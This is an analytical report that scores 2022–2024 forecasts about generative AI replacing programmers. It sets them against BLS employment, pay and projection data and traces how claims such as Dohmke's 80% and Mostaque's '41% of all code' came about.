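# Scoring 2022 to 2024 predictions about generative AI replacing programmers

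## How job forecasts are scored and who counts as a programmer

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached a mass audience on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could also write programs. Over the next two years, executives, forecasters, economists and working programmers publicly predicted how it would affect programming jobs. Some expected the occupation to shrink quickly or disappear, while others expected it to grow. Four years of data on code, productivity, employment and pay now make it possible to check many of those predictions and find where the failed ones went wrong.

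GitHub Copilot, which went on sale in mid-2022, suggests snippets and completes lines inside a programmer's editor, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. ChatGPT wrote code in response to requests in ordinary English, and users copied it out. OpenAI followed it on 14 March 2023 with GPT-4, a much stronger model. Coding agents, which came into wide use from 2025, plan a change, write it, run the program and correct the errors over many steps with little human input. Most people who made forecasts before 2025 knew only assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, so their forecasts may have come true or failed because of a kind of tool they had never used.

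Such predictions are much older than ChatGPT. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), by a teacher in a computer science department, collects them, starting with COBOL, which a committee designed in 1959 and 1960 to read like English so that more people could program. In 1981 a small British company sold a program generator named The Last One, on the theory that no one would need to write another program. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming a profession with no future.

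### Which forecasts qualify

A forecast qualifies for scoring if it meets four conditions:

- The forecaster made it in public.
- A reader can trace it to its original source, such as a talk, a post or a paper. A later paraphrase is not enough, because quotations tend to get sharper as people repeat them.
- It dates from 30 November 2022 to 31 December 2024. Anyone forecasting later had already seen coding agents at work.
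- It is specific about programming work. "AI will transform the economy" does not qualify.

These conditions don't correct for bias in which predictions get quoted. Reporters repeat striking statements and ignore unremarkable ones, such as an engineering manager's expectation that the team will stay the same size. Any set of famous predictions therefore over-represents bold claims, and its failure rate is a poor estimate of how wrong informed people were in general. The list of predictions since 1959 has the same weakness because its author looked for people who had announced the end of programming. Its long run of failures is evidence about people who make such announcements, but not much evidence about everyone else.

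### From "AI writes the code" to "the jobs go"

Most of the predictions rest on a chain of four claims:

1. AI writes the code.
2. Programmers get faster as a result.
3. Employers need fewer programmers.
4. The jobs go.

Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. AI may write most of a program's code but save little time if programmers spend the hours they gain checking it. Programmers may get faster, but their employers may order more software rather than cut jobs. One company may need fewer programmers while others that couldn't afford custom software before start hiring them.

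Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, design, testing and repairs. If AI wrote all of the code instantly and without mistakes, the remaining work would still take 60% of a week, so the programmer would get through about 1.7 times as much as before (1/0.6). A forecaster who predicted that AI would write 100% of the code would be right, but would be badly wrong to infer that one person could replace ten. A prediction that makes several claims like these therefore gets a separate verdict on each.

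Employment can fall because interest rates rise or because companies hired too many people during the pandemic, so a forecaster can predict the number of jobs correctly but be wrong about why it changed. Economists call a fall in an occupation's employment *displacement* only if it happens because AI does the work. To show displacement, they need a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what employment would have been without AI.

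### Five verdicts

Scoring a forecast requires a measure, a threshold and a date. Together these are its *resolution criteria*. "Employment of software developers in the official US survey will be at least 10% lower in 2027 than in 2022" has all of them. "Programmers are finished" has none. The possible verdicts are:

- *Right*: the date has passed, and the measure reached the threshold.
- *Wrong*: the date has passed, and the measure did not reach it.
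- *On pace*: the date is still ahead, and the data so far lie close to the path that the forecast implies.
- *Off pace*: the date is still ahead, and the data have moved away from that path.
- *Unscorable*: the measure, the threshold or the date is missing, and no fair reading supplies it.

The two interim verdicts depend on an assumption about how employment changes between the forecast and its deadline. If someone predicted in 2022 that employment would fall 20% by 2030, a steady percentage decline would put it about 8% down by 2025. But the forecaster may have expected no decline until 2028 and a steep one after that. "Off pace" is therefore a weaker finding than "wrong", and such a forecaster could fairly object to it.

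Whether a vague forecast counts as correct can depend on the measure used to score it. An invented but typical forecast from the end of 2022 is that AI will eliminate a fifth of programmers' jobs within a few years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the number of full-time computer programmers each year in its *Employed full time* series. The count was 387,000 in 2021, 422,000 in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025.

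| Years compared | Change in full-time computer programmers | Verdict on "a fifth" |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | −23% | Right |
| 2022 to 2025 | −17% | Wrong |
| 2021 to 2025 | −9% | Wrong |

All of these are fair readings of "within a few years". If "programmers" means software developers, a far larger occupation with about 1.7 million jobs in both 2024 and 2025, the claim looks wrong whichever end year one picks. None of these readings shows whether AI was the cause.

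### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability, and for them a finer measure exists. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score of one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

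Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that the number of full-time computer programmers will be at least a fifth below its 2022 level, once for 2024 and once for 2025. Ann gives 90% both times and Ben gives 30%. By 2024 the count had fallen by more than a fifth, so o is 1. Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. By 2025 the count had recovered to less than a fifth below its 2022 level, so o is 0, and Ann scores 0.81 and Ben 0.09. Ann averages 0.41 and Ben 0.29, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Ann's average is worse than Ben's because her 2025 forecast missed by more than his 2024 forecast did.

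Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating to sound bold or hedging to sound careful.

Few executives attach a probability to the predictions they make on stage. Treating a confident "will" as 100% would assign the speaker a number they never gave, so the Brier score suits forecasting platforms and the few individuals who gave odds. Everyone else's predictions have to be judged with the five verdicts.

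### Programmers and developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats software developers and computer programmers as separate occupations, although in everyday speech "programmer", "developer" and "software engineer" mean the same thing. A *software developer* works out what users need, designs the software and plans how its parts fit together. Developers need a strong background in programming, but BLS describes writing code as "not their primary responsibility" in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. A *computer programmer* turns somebody else's design into working code, then tests and repairs it. According to O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, part of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, programmers work from specifications written by developers or other people.

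In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the duties of programmers and developers overlap in some businesses, where programmers take on design. The Bureau classifies workers by what they do, whatever their job title. When a job fits more than one occupation, the official guideline is to choose the one that requires the most skill. A programmer who takes on enough design work can therefore move from the programmer count to the developer count without changing jobs.

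Around 2000 the occupations were about the same size. The yearly figures for full-time employees, from the programmer series and the matching Bureau of Labor Statistics series for developers, then went in opposite directions:

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 |
| 2005 | 524,000 | 778,000 |
| 2010 | 429,000 | 973,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 |
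| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 |

The developer series stops in 2019 because the government reclassified the occupation. By then there were four developers for every programmer.

The claim that programmers are vanishing can be true and still mislead. Rogelberg (2025), in the Fortune article *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported that the number of computer programmers had reached its lowest level since 1980. That was correct for the narrow occupation, but not for everyone who builds software, a group more than ten times as large by BLS job counts. Full-time programmer employment also fell by more between 2000 and 2003, long before generative AI, than between 2022 and 2024 (197,000 compared with 97,000).

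The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto use a third grouping that pools the programming-heavy occupations, which employ about 3.7% of US workers. The word *coder* is best kept for that group.

### Where the numbers come from

| Source | Who supplies the information | What it leaves out or blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employers, in a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces | Self-employed people; sudden changes |
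| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Households, every month | Small occupations, where the figures jump about |
| BLS employment projections | BLS, which combines OEWS with other data and adds the self-employed | Anything that happens within a year |
| Online job postings | Job sites and the employers that advertise on them | Whether anyone got the job |
| Payroll records | Companies that run other firms' payrolls | Firms that are not their customers |

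OEWS is the most detailed count and the slowest to show changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) pools six half-yearly panels of employers for each yearly estimate. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that the May 2025 figures rest on panels from November 2022 to May 2025, with a response rate of 66%. If every employer had cut an occupation's share of its staff by 12% in the autumn of 2024, only the last two panels would include the cut, so the published fall would be roughly 4%. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS does not encourage using these figures to follow changes over time. Forecasters and their critics do so anyway because there is no better count of occupations by employer. The May 2025 panel is also too early to capture much of the effect of coding agents.

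The CPS is quicker but much noisier. Its count of full-time programmers fell 10% between 2015 and 2016 and regained half of that loss the next year, before generative AI could have been the cause. This yearly series, the source of most of the figures above, also leaves out the self-employed, so a programmer who goes freelance is no longer counted.

Estimates of the number of programmers also differ by source. For 2024, the household survey gives 325,000 full-time programmers, while BLS's projections programme gives 121,200 programmer jobs of every kind. One likely reason is that people describe their own work in the household survey, while employers classify jobs by duties in the employer survey. The counts also differed in 2000, when employers reported 530,730 programmers in the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the household survey gave 689,000 full-time programmers.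 Since then, the occupation has shrunk by about half on the household figures and by more than three quarters on the others. A forecast about the size of the decline therefore needs to name its source, and scoring should use that source for both the starting and ending figures.

### Exposure

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up, or that people already use it for. It is not a job forecast, though it can look like one. The best-known estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, the non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

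Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether access to a language model could cut the time for each of 19,265 O*NET tasks by at least half without loss of quality. Tasks fell into three classes: not exposed, directly exposed (a chatbot alone would be enough), and exposed only with additional software built around the model. The main measure, β, counts a directly exposed task as 1 and a task that needs extra software as one half. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two directly exposed and four needing extra software, has a β of (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 40%.

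On this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. But when the human raters counted only what existing models could do without added software, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. Occupations that depend on programming skill scored high on every version of the measure.

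Eloundou and colleagues did not offer their study as a forecast of employment, and it cannot be scored as one. They gave no date for adoption and did not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Even taken at face value, the time saving is smaller than it sounds. If half of a worker's tasks are exposed, all tasks take equally long, and each exposed task takes half the time with AI, the worker saves a quarter of the week.

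Many reporters still read the paper as a forecast of job losses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Stonemasons Should Be Fine in the Brave New World* said close to 20% of workers would find about half of their tasks "automated to some extent", although its subheading noted that the research did not predict job loss. Vice reported that OpenAI was betting that a vast majority of workers would have part of their jobs automated. The headline of KnowTechie's *Can ChatGPT do your job?* included the answer "OpenAI says yes, at least 19% of you". Fortune (2023) wrote that the research seemingly validated workers' worries. The paper's wording is partly to blame. Its abstract describes workers' tasks as "affected" and "impacted", which a hurried reader can easily take to mean "lost", and the definition of exposure comes several pages later.

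Cohere, a company that sells language models, reports in *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) that the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have also cited the study, and that proposals in the US Senate have referred to it. The post points to newer research that updates the scores as AI improves, in which occupations with higher exposure lost more employment. Exposure may therefore be related to employment, but showing this requires employment data, which the 2023 scores don't include.

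The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined three estimates of what AI could do, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, with two based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It ranked occupations against each other, so "very high" means high compared with other jobs. The three theoretical estimates assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. BLS warns that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline", and its projections differ within the top category, which contains 206 occupations, as TechInformed reported. BLS projects 5% fewer jobs by 2035 for customer service representatives and growth of nearly 4% for web developers, though both are in that category.

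## US programming jobs and pay since 2022, compared with official projections

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US employers had 1,534,790 software developers on their payrolls in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The newest count, from May 2025, was 1,687,890, an increase of 10%. The number of computer programmers, a far smaller occupation, fell in every official series.

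The table below separates the official series because only figures in the same row can be safely compared. "All jobs" marks totals from the BLS projections programme, which include self-employed workers.

| Series | Counts | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, employer survey | 1,534,790 (2022); 1,654,440 (2024); 1,687,890 (2025) | +10% |
| Developers, all jobs | about 1.70 million (2023); 1,693,800 (2024); 1,717,800 (2025) | about +1% |
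| Programmers, employer survey | 109,870 (2024); 92,230 (2025) | −16% |
| Programmers, all jobs | 139,400 (2023); 121,200 (2024) | −13% |
| Programmers, household survey, full-time | 422,000 (2022); 325,000 (2024); 352,000 (2025) | −17% |

The employer counts for 2024 come from *Software Developers salary* and *Computer Programmers salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev, which are unofficial copies of Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data. The 2023 figure for developers is inferred from BLS projections. GIXtools' *10-year forecast shows growth in network architect jobs while sysadmin roles shrink* reported that BLS projected 303,700 more developers by 2033. BLS put that growth at 17.9%, so the starting count must have been between 1,692,000 and 1,701,000.

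The two developer rows differ because most of the growth came early. From 2023 to 2025 the all-jobs total rose by only 1% to 1.5%. The 10% rise in the employer survey also includes some hiring from before ChatGPT, because each yearly estimate pools three years of responses. The May 2022 figure still contained answers from late 2019 and 2020, so the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 reached the published numbers with a delay. The estimate rose 2% in the year to May 2025. That figure is a little uncertain because BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025) warns that faulty payroll records from Colorado may have marginally affected the national figures for 2024.

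Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, also found that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. The comparison can't yet be extended past 2025, since BLS will not publish its May 2026 count until 2027.

News about layoffs at software companies is a poor guide to these totals because software publishers employed only 10% of developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Firms that design computer systems for clients employed 29%, finance and insurance 11%, and manufacturing 8%.

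### The programming jobs that "vanished"

In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that more than a quarter of US computer programming jobs had disappeared in two years. Rogelberg's Fortune article on the report gave the underlying figure, a 27.5% fall in the 12-month average of programmer employment since about 2023. The US had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom. By early 2025 the number was back near its 1980 level, although total US employment had grown by nearly 75% over the same period. Programming was among the ten hardest-hit of more than 420 occupations.

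The Post's figure came from the household survey and covered only the narrow occupation of computer programmer. The number of software developers in that survey fell by 0.3% over the same period, so the headline did not apply to most people who build software.

The household survey also showed a partial recovery, with 8% more full-time programmers in 2025 than in 2024, while the employer survey showed a 16% fall between May 2024 and May 2025. Neither figure is conclusive, because the household survey is noisy and the employer survey is slower to reflect changes, so part of the fall it recorded probably happened in 2023 or 2024. The sources all show a fall in programmer employment since 2022, of between a sixth and a third.

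The decline in programmer jobs began before ChatGPT. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers* puts the BLS count for 2019 at 213,900 jobs, so the occupation had shrunk 35% by 2023, or about 10% a year. BLS revised its occupational definitions around then, which may account for some of that loss. TPRI's *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026), from a research group at Boston University, notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been in decline for decades. Employment fell faster than the earlier average in 2024 (13%) and 2025 (16%), which is consistent with an effect of AI, but the counts alone can't show that AI was the cause. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told the Post that the programmers' troubles looked "at least partly" like an early effect of AI.

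Some of the missing programmers may have kept their jobs but been counted as developers. Adding the two occupations together avoids this problem. Their combined employment rose 0.9%, from 1,764,310 in May 2024 to 1,780,120 a year later, as programmer jobs fell by 17,640 and developer jobs rose by 33,450.

### Pay after inflation

Median pay for developers rose 6.9%, from $127,260 in May 2022 to $135,980 in May 2025. The US consumer price index rose 10% over the same period, from 292.3 to 321.5, so median pay fell 2.8% after adjusting for inflation.

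| Yearly pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $71,280 | $82,460 | +15.7% | +5.2% |
| Developers, median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| Developers, highest-paid tenth earn more than | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8.4% | −1.5% |
| Developers, mean | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11.4% | +1.3% |
| All US occupations, mean | $61,900 | $69,770 | +12.7% | +2.5% |

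Software developers' mean pay rose faster than inflation from 2022 to 2025, but slightly more slowly than the mean for all occupations. Developers earned 2.15 times that mean in 2022 and 2.12 times in 2025. The 2022 mean for all occupations is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

Adjusted for inflation, pay fell after 2023. BLS also publishes a combined median for developers and software testers, which BestColleges' *Top 10 Fastest-Growing Coding Jobs* gives as $124,200 for 2022 ($136,600 in May 2025 dollars). It was $130,160 in 2023 ($137,600), $131,450 in 2024 ($134,500) and $134,040 in 2025 ($134,000). Programmers' median pay fell more in real terms, by nearly 5%, because it rose only from $99,700 in May 2023 to $100,390 in May 2025 while prices rose 5.7%.

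A change in who holds the jobs can hide a pay cut or look like a raise. Suppose a company's five developers earn $90,000, $110,000, $130,000, $150,000 and $170,000, so the median is $130,000. If the lowest-paid developer leaves and the company doesn't hire another beginner, the median rises to $140,000, although nobody has had a raise. If employers hired fewer juniors after 2022, like-for-like pay fell by more than the 2.8% drop in the published median.

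The pay table gives some reason to suspect this, because pay at the bottom of the range rose much faster than in the middle, as it would if beginners had become rarer. Employers could have produced the same pattern by paying beginners more, and the table can't show which happened. The evidence on later demand is clearer. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software job postings in the year to May 2026, so median pay may well rise in the next counts mostly because a larger share of programmers are senior, not because of raises.

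The survey also counts base pay, commissions and production bonuses but excludes other bonuses, which can be a large part of developers' income at the biggest technology companies. BLS adjusts wages from the older responses to the current date, so a sudden change in pay would show up late, as a sudden change in employment does.

### Job postings

Job postings change faster than payroll counts and look much worse. US software development postings tracked by the job-search site Indeed peaked in 2022, when technology companies were hiring heavily, and then fell far below their pre-pandemic level. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that they had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

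Software job postings stood at about 72.5 in the latest data, where 100 is the pre-pandemic level. That is 15% higher than in February 2025, which implies a level of about 63 then. Postings have therefore recovered roughly a quarter of the way from that level to 100, and even at 100 they would be below their 2022 peak.

Postings can fall this far while employment rises because they measure attempts to hire, and most hiring replaces people who leave. For example, an employer with 100 developers that loses ten a year to other companies and wants to grow by five will advertise 15 jobs. If it then stops growing, and only five developers leave the next year because jobs elsewhere are harder to find, it will advertise five. Its postings have fallen by two thirds, but it still has 105 developers.

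BLS expects about 95,300 openings for software developers a year until 2035. About 82% of these would replace people who retire or change occupation, according to the *software developers* page on WageDex, a site that republishes the figures. The openings exclude moves between employers within the occupation, which also lead to job advertisements.

The slump in job postings is good evidence that it became harder to get a software job, especially a first one, but weak evidence that people with such jobs lost them. It cannot confirm a forecast that employment would fall. Because it followed an exceptional boom, it also can't establish the cause. Measuring how much AI contributed requires studies that compare occupations or firms.

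### How BLS makes its projections

Every year BLS publishes projections of employment ten years ahead, for about 830 occupations. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), an article in the Bureau's own journal, and the Bureau's technical notes describe the order of the work:

1. BLS projects the labour force from the size and age of the population and the share of each group that works or looks for work.
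2. It projects the whole economy on the assumption of full employment in the final year. Recessions and booms along the way do not enter the calculation.
3. It divides that economy into industries and projects the output and jobs of each.
4. It divides each industry's jobs among occupations, and changes an occupation's share where it sees good evidence that the share will shift.

Developers made up 21.3% of workers in computer systems design in May 2022. BLS projected that this industry would add 386,800 jobs between 2024 and 2034, which would include 82,400 developers if their share stayed the same. The same calculation gives 32,900 more developers at software publishers and 14,600 at companies that run computing infrastructure. Together, the three industries would add about 130,000 developers, nearly half of the 267,700 that BLS projected for the whole economy. Much of the projected growth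 in developer jobs thus depends on growth in the industries that employ them. AI can lower the projection only if BLS expects those industries to grow less or to need a smaller share of developers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that productivity and technology will keep advancing at their historical pace. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) considers what would happen if AI made productivity grow faster. If the gain were equal in all industries, the employment projections would not change, because the labour force determines the number of workers in the calculation and the same people would produce more. An unequal gain could move jobs between industries. The method could account for that, but BLS has no data on how unequal the gain would be. It prefers the historical pattern to adjustments it calls "highly speculative".

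BLS projections assume full employment, so they can show workers moving from one occupation to another but cannot show mass unemployment. A BLS projection of rising total employment is therefore not evidence against a forecast that AI will leave millions without work.

Partly for this reason, BLS presents its projections as what it would expect under its assumptions, not as forecasts. If the assumptions fail, the numbers will be off. BLS advises readers to look more at the direction and relative size of a change than at the exact figure. It also warns that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

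BLS makes some allowance for AI in its occupational projections, expecting it to create work for software developers and contribute to the decline in programmer jobs. When it projected 26% growth in developer jobs from 2022 to 2032, it cited "the continued expansion of software development for artificial intelligence" (as reprinted by the careers site Vault), and it gives the same reason in its text for 2025 to 2035. For programmers, it expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks and give some of the harder ones to developers. In its article on the 2024 projections, BLS argues that new technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected. That is a reasonable reading of the past, but the more alarming forecasters dispute whether AI will follow the same pattern.

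### Scoring the projections for developers

BLS says its projections are not forecasts, but students, career counsellors and state agencies use them to judge which jobs will be in demand, and journalists quote them as predictions. Scoring the projections shows those users how accurate they have been so far. A miss might mean that BLS judged an occupation badly, or that one of its stated assumptions was wrong.

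BLS projections give figures only for the first and last years, so scoring one partway through requires assuming a path between them. The simplest is a straight line. The projection from 2024 is the clearest example because the counts come from the same series. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 developers in 2024 and 1,961,400 in 2034, an increase of 267,600, or 26,760 a year. A straight line therefore gives about 1,720,600 in 2025. BLS counted 1,717,800, which is 2,800 jobs (less than 0.2%) lower, so employment is on pace with the projection. Assuming a steady percentage increase instead gives 1,718,800 and the same conclusion.

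One year of data makes this a weak test. A forecast of no growth from 2024 would have missed by only 24,000 jobs, or 1.4%. The gap of 2,800 jobs is also well within sampling error. For May 2022, BLS put the relative standard error of its developer count at 0.4%, or about 6,000 jobs.

On a straight line, the projection from 2023 adds 30,370 jobs a year. Starting from 1,692,000 to 1,701,000 developers, it reaches between 1,753,000 and 1,762,000 in 2025. The count of 1,717,800 is 35,000 to 44,000 below that. The gap is only about 2% of all developers, but the projection was about growth, and it is off pace because less than half of the growth due by 2025 had happened.

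The 2022 projection, which BLS published in September 2023, was the most optimistic. According to Entrepreneur, it showed developers gaining more jobs than any occupation except home health and personal care aides. The projected growth of 26% over ten years implies 7.8% by 2025 on a straight line, and the employer survey shows 10%. This comparison is rough because the projection includes the self-employed and the survey does not. The all-jobs count for 2025 was 1,717,800, which would match the projected 7.8% growth if the 2022 count had been 1,593,500, or 3.8% above that year's employer survey. In 2024 and 2025 the all-jobs count was about 2% above the survey. A similar gap in 2022 would mean a lower starting count and faster growth, so employment is on the projected line or slightly ahead of it.

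| Starting year | Projected ten-year growth | Straight line for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | +7.8% since 2022 | +10% (employer survey) | On pace |
| 2023 | 17.9% | 1,753,000 to 1,762,000 | 1,717,800 | Off pace |
| 2024 | 15.8% | 1,720,600 | 1,717,800 | On pace |

Only the projections starting from 2022 and 2023 fall within this report's forecast period. The projection starting from 2024, which BLS published in August 2025, is included for comparison. News reports often give slightly lower growth, 17% from 2023 and 15% from 2024, because they quote the combined figure for developers and testers.

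The 2022 projection, the boldest, is on pace while the more modest 2023 projection is not, because they started from different points. The 2022 projection began from a low count, and the jump in the figures between 2022 and 2023 helped put it on pace. The 2023 projection began after the jump, and growth was slow over the next two years. If that slow growth continues, the count will fall below the 2022 projection as well.

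### A worsening outlook

BLS has lowered its projected ten-year growth for developers each year, from 26% to 17.9%, then to 15.8%, and to 10% in August 2026. Although each new projection ends a year later, the projected number of developers has also fallen, from about 2.0 million in 2033 to 1,961,400 in 2034 and 1,892,600 in 2035. Linear interpolation puts the 2033 figure at about 2.0 million in the projection from 2023, 1,934,600 in the one from 2024 and 1,857,600 in the one from 2025, a drop of roughly 140,000 in two years.

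A weaker economy does not explain the latest cut, because BLS raised its projection for total US employment growth from 3.1% between 2024 and 2034 to 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. It lowered projected growth for computer and mathematical occupations from 10.1% to 7.3%, which moved them from the second-fastest growing of 22 groups to the fifth. It also lowered expected openings for developers from 115,200 a year to 95,300.

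Employment can therefore be "on pace" with a projection that BLS has since lowered. The 2024 projection needs about 27,100 more developers a year from 2025 to reach its total in 2034. BLS now expects 17,470 a year, which would leave the occupation about 86,000 short. The new projection still has developer employment growing about three times as fast as employment overall, and BLS has not projected a decline for developers in any of these four rounds. Forecasts that the occupation would collapse also contradicted the official outlook, though that outlook assumes that technological change will not speed up.

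### Scoring the projections for programmers

BLS correctly projected that programmer jobs would fall, but they fell much faster than it expected. It projected a 9.6% decline over ten years, from 139,400 jobs in 2023 to 126,000 in 2033, which on a straight line would have left about 138,100 in 2024. BLS counted 121,200 that year, a larger drop in one year than it had projected for the whole decade.

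From that lower base, BLS projected a further fall of 6% by 2034, which implies a loss of about 0.6% in the first year. Employers reported a loss of 16%. Employment has fallen faster than either projection implied, and only a sustained recovery could bring it back in line, in an occupation that has been shrinking since about 2000. The exact yearly falls are unreliable because the occupation is small and the employer survey is slow to reflect changes, but only a very large error would close the gap.

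BLS projects that programming jobs will decline 7.3% from 2025 to 2035, according to WageDex. Each year, BLS has started from a lower count and projected another slow decline. Its method assumes gradual change, so it produces this pattern when an occupation shrinks quickly, whatever the cause.

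## Forecasts that AI would write most code

In 2023 and 2024, Matt Welsh, a computer scientist with an AI startup, and the heads of GitHub, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services made prominent forecasts, mainly about who would write the code. All four sold AI tools or the computing that runs them, so they had a commercial reason to talk up adoption. They were right about the direction. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from about a quarter in October 2024 to three quarters in April 2026. Their timing is harder to score because only one of the four gave a date in those years, and he hedged it.

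### Welsh and Huang

Welsh's essay "The End of Programming" appeared in the January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Welsh had been a professor at Harvard and an engineering director at Google before co-founding Fixie.ai, which was building AI to support software teams. "Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding", a later article in the same magazine, opens with the essay's image of programmers as dinosaurs waiting for a meteor.

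Welsh wrote that "Programming will be obsolete" and made two claims. The first was that AI systems that people train, rather than program, would replace most software, "for all but very specialized applications". The second was that AI would write whatever simple programs were still needed, leaving people with a supervisory role at best. He set no date for either. The closest he came was to say he would be amazed if universities still taught computer science the same way in 30 years, "or even 10 years", which puts the earliest check in 2033. In slides from May 2023, *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) argued that people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped. This argument doesn't help date either claim.

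Neither claim can be scored. So far, coding agents mostly write ordinary source code in the same languages people use, and they have produced a great deal more of it, which is close to the opposite of trained models replacing programs. The claim about supervision looks much better so far, at least at the companies that build AI.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, "It is our job to create computing technology such that nobody has to program." He added that the programming language would be human language and that everybody was now a programmer. He also said the usual advice that children must learn computer science was almost exactly the opposite of the truth. Huang was describing an aim, with no date, and people could still program even if they didn't have to, but many people retold his remarks as a forecast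 that coding would disappear.

His remark therefore can't be scored either. If he meant that an untrained person can get a small working program by asking for it, that was already true when he spoke. If he meant that nobody needs to understand code, that was still false in April 2026, when Google had engineers approve the code that AI wrote.

### Dohmke's 80%

Thomas Dohmke, then CEO of GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the AI coding assistant Copilot, told Freethink in 2023 that "sooner than later, 80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot." He added that this did not mean replacing developers, who would have more time for the other 20%. He expected people to keep reviewing all the code for the foreseeable future, and thought the balance between writing code and generating it would probably shift "over the next decade".

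In 2022, Dohmke had given a more specific timeline than "sooner than later". In a CNBC interview that NBC Connecticut republished as *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*, he expected AI to write up to 80% of code within five years, so by 2027. He hedged that forecast too, saying "It's not an exact science".

It isn't entirely clear what the 80% measures. The CNBC article describes it in one place as the share of code and in another as the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers would accept. In 2023 programmers accepted about 30% of suggestions, according to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, while GitHub put Copilot's share of its users' code at 46%. Both figures can be correct. If Copilot offers 100 one-line suggestions, and a programmer accepts 30 and types 35 other lines by hand, the acceptance rate is 30% and Copilot's share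 of the code is 30/65, or 46%. In the CNBC article, the Microsoft board member Reid Hoffman also confused a 35% acceptance rate with a 35% rise in productivity.

Tech Wire Asia reported a looser version from GitHub's own research, that about 80% of code would be written "with AI", which could include code that a person wrote with a little help. Dohmke's forecast is better read as a share of code, because in both interviews he started from Copilot's share at the time (40%, then 46%) and limited it to files where Copilot was switched on.

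### How "41% of all code" came about

Others soon left out that limit. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at the Abundance360 summit that GitHub's data showed "41% of all code right now is AI-generated" (DailyAI, 2023). The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* gave the figure as 41% of the code on GitHub, alongside the forecast about jobs in its headline.

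GitHub had published a much narrower claim, about Copilot users only. In a February 2023 post, GitHub (2023) said Copilot had generated 27% of the code in these developers' files in June 2022, and that the average was now 46%, or 61% in Java. A second GitHub post the same day described the earlier figure as 27% of "developers' code", without saying which developers. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer, quoted Microsoft as saying that 40% of the code Copilot users were checking in was "AI-generated and unmodified". Lenz, a claim-checking site, traces that figure to a Microsoft article of March 2023.

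| Who | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dohmke, interview | 46% | Code in files where Copilot is enabled |
| Microsoft | 40% | Code that Copilot users check in |
| GitHub, second post | 27%, for 2022 | "Developers' code" |
| Mostaque | 41% | All code |

Dubach concludes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that Mostaque extended GitHub's figure for Copilot users to all code. The number 41 doesn't match any of the published figures, though it is close to Microsoft's.

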